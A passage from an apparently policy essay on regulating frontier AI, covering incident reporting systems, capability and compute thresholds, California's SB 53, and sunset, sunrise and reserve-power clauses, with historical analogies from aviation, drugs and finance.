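Chernobyl met all five conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency could draft treaties, the Soviet Union was already a member, and fallout had spread across Europe. COVID-19 crossed every border, but governments disputed its origin and competed for vaccines. They took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which has no direct means of enforcement. The list is based on a few famous cases and has not been tested, so it is only a rough guide.

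The incidents of 2026 met some of the conditions. OpenAI identified the cause of the Hugging Face breach within days of its disclosure, other incidents affected Germany and Australia, and American legislators had bills ready. But AI has no equivalent of the atomic agency, the leading governments see one another as competitors, and no treaty followed.

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, names the breach as one of two events that made safety dominate the AI debate in September, along with an Anthropic researcher's public resignation. By his count, safety has taken over the debate about once a year since an open letter called for a pause in 2023. Congress had passed none of the bills by early December. California, which already had a frontier law and an agency to receive reports, produced detailed recommendations within four months. This fits Elmore's view that preparation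 determines what a warning achieves. But preparation does not reduce the other danger of relying on warnings, that the first serious failure could be the catastrophe.

### Designs that combine early rules with later evidence

Near misses can supply evidence before a disaster because they are common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. American aviation workers have sent more than two million reports to a confidential system since 1975. NASA runs the system because it does not regulate airlines. It removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone.

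When the federal railway regulator set up a similar system, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. AI developers may behave more like the railways, because they compete hard and have few of the trade unions that help run other aviation schemes. Compulsory reporting avoids this problem but gives companies a reason to look for gaps. Some American states did not require companies to report thefts of encrypted data, and companies did not report them even when the thieves had taken the key. States that closed the gap had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

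People are less candid when they fear punishment, so governments probably need a confidential channel for reporting near misses alongside compulsory reports of serious events. Social media had neither, and according to Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), policymakers were largely unaware of its harms until crises forced them to react. California's freeway ban on Waymo shows the benefit of acting on near misses.

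Legislators can also write a duty that begins when a test shows that a model has reached a certain ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Such a duty exempts weak models and can apply before anyone is harmed. The best support for this approach comes from company practice, such as Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4. SB 53 requires developers to keep their promises to apply such safeguards but lets them choose the thresholds that trigger them.

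The weakness of this design is that the risks are hard to measure. California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would require officials to recognise when it is happening. Kapoor and colleagues argue that most tests of progress towards it use tasks whose results are easy to check, and that AI does much worse on open-ended research. In their own trial, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. Competent assessors could therefore easily disagree about whether a duty had begun.

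Lawmakers therefore often use training computation as a substitute, since a developer can estimate it in advance. But a fixed threshold covers more models over time. Crowell & Moring's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* quotes a forecast that about 30 models will exceed SB 53's threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition would burden fairly harmless models.

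An agency with the power to update definitions could move the threshold, but the California Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. A clause reproduced in its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the department to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by January 2027 and every year after that. The department must aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. The required review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which left out the Hugging Face breach.

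The NIH's rules on recombinant DNA are the strongest argument for delegating substantial authority to an agency, because officials relaxed them as evidence accumulated. Delegation also carries a risk. China's regulator can expand a ban on speech as quickly as it can correct an error. A legislature could reduce that risk by letting an agency add events to a reporting list or adjust a technical threshold, but not create new prohibitions.

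Dickinson and Frazier want sunset clauses, under which rules expire unless evidence justifies renewing them. Such a clause forces a decision instead of relying on officials to revisit a rule, and it might have made Congress reconsider Sarbanes-Oxley's audit requirements sooner. But a rule against catastrophes would come up for renewal after several years without one, which could mean either that the rule had worked or that it had not been needed. If Coffee is right about finance, industry also has the most influence during such periods. A compulsory public review before the renewal vote would help if the law had already named the reviewers and specified what they must measure.

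Dickinson and Frazier also propose "sunrise" clauses, which delay a rule until, for example, an agency has the expertise to enforce it. The Commission's first plan for postponing the EU's high-risk duties worked similarly, but it included a final deadline. Without one, the people writing the standards could have delayed the law indefinitely.

Legislators can also finish a bill in advance and wait until it can pass. The 1938 drug law passed this way after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. The FRONTIER Act also grew out of a draft written before the Hugging Face breach. A prepared bill can still fail, as the FRONTIER Act may. It can also solve a different problem from the one that got it passed, as the 1962 drug law largely did.

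Passing the law and holding its powers in reserve is faster still. Self-driving permits work this way, because the regulator already has the power to suspend them. Britain did something similar by accident when the Grok scandal led ministers to bring into force an existing offence of creating sexual deepfakes. But the offence had gone unused for more than seven months, when it might have deterred some of the people who made the images. A reserve power should therefore have a start date or a stated trigger, so that officials do not leave it unused until someone has been hurt.
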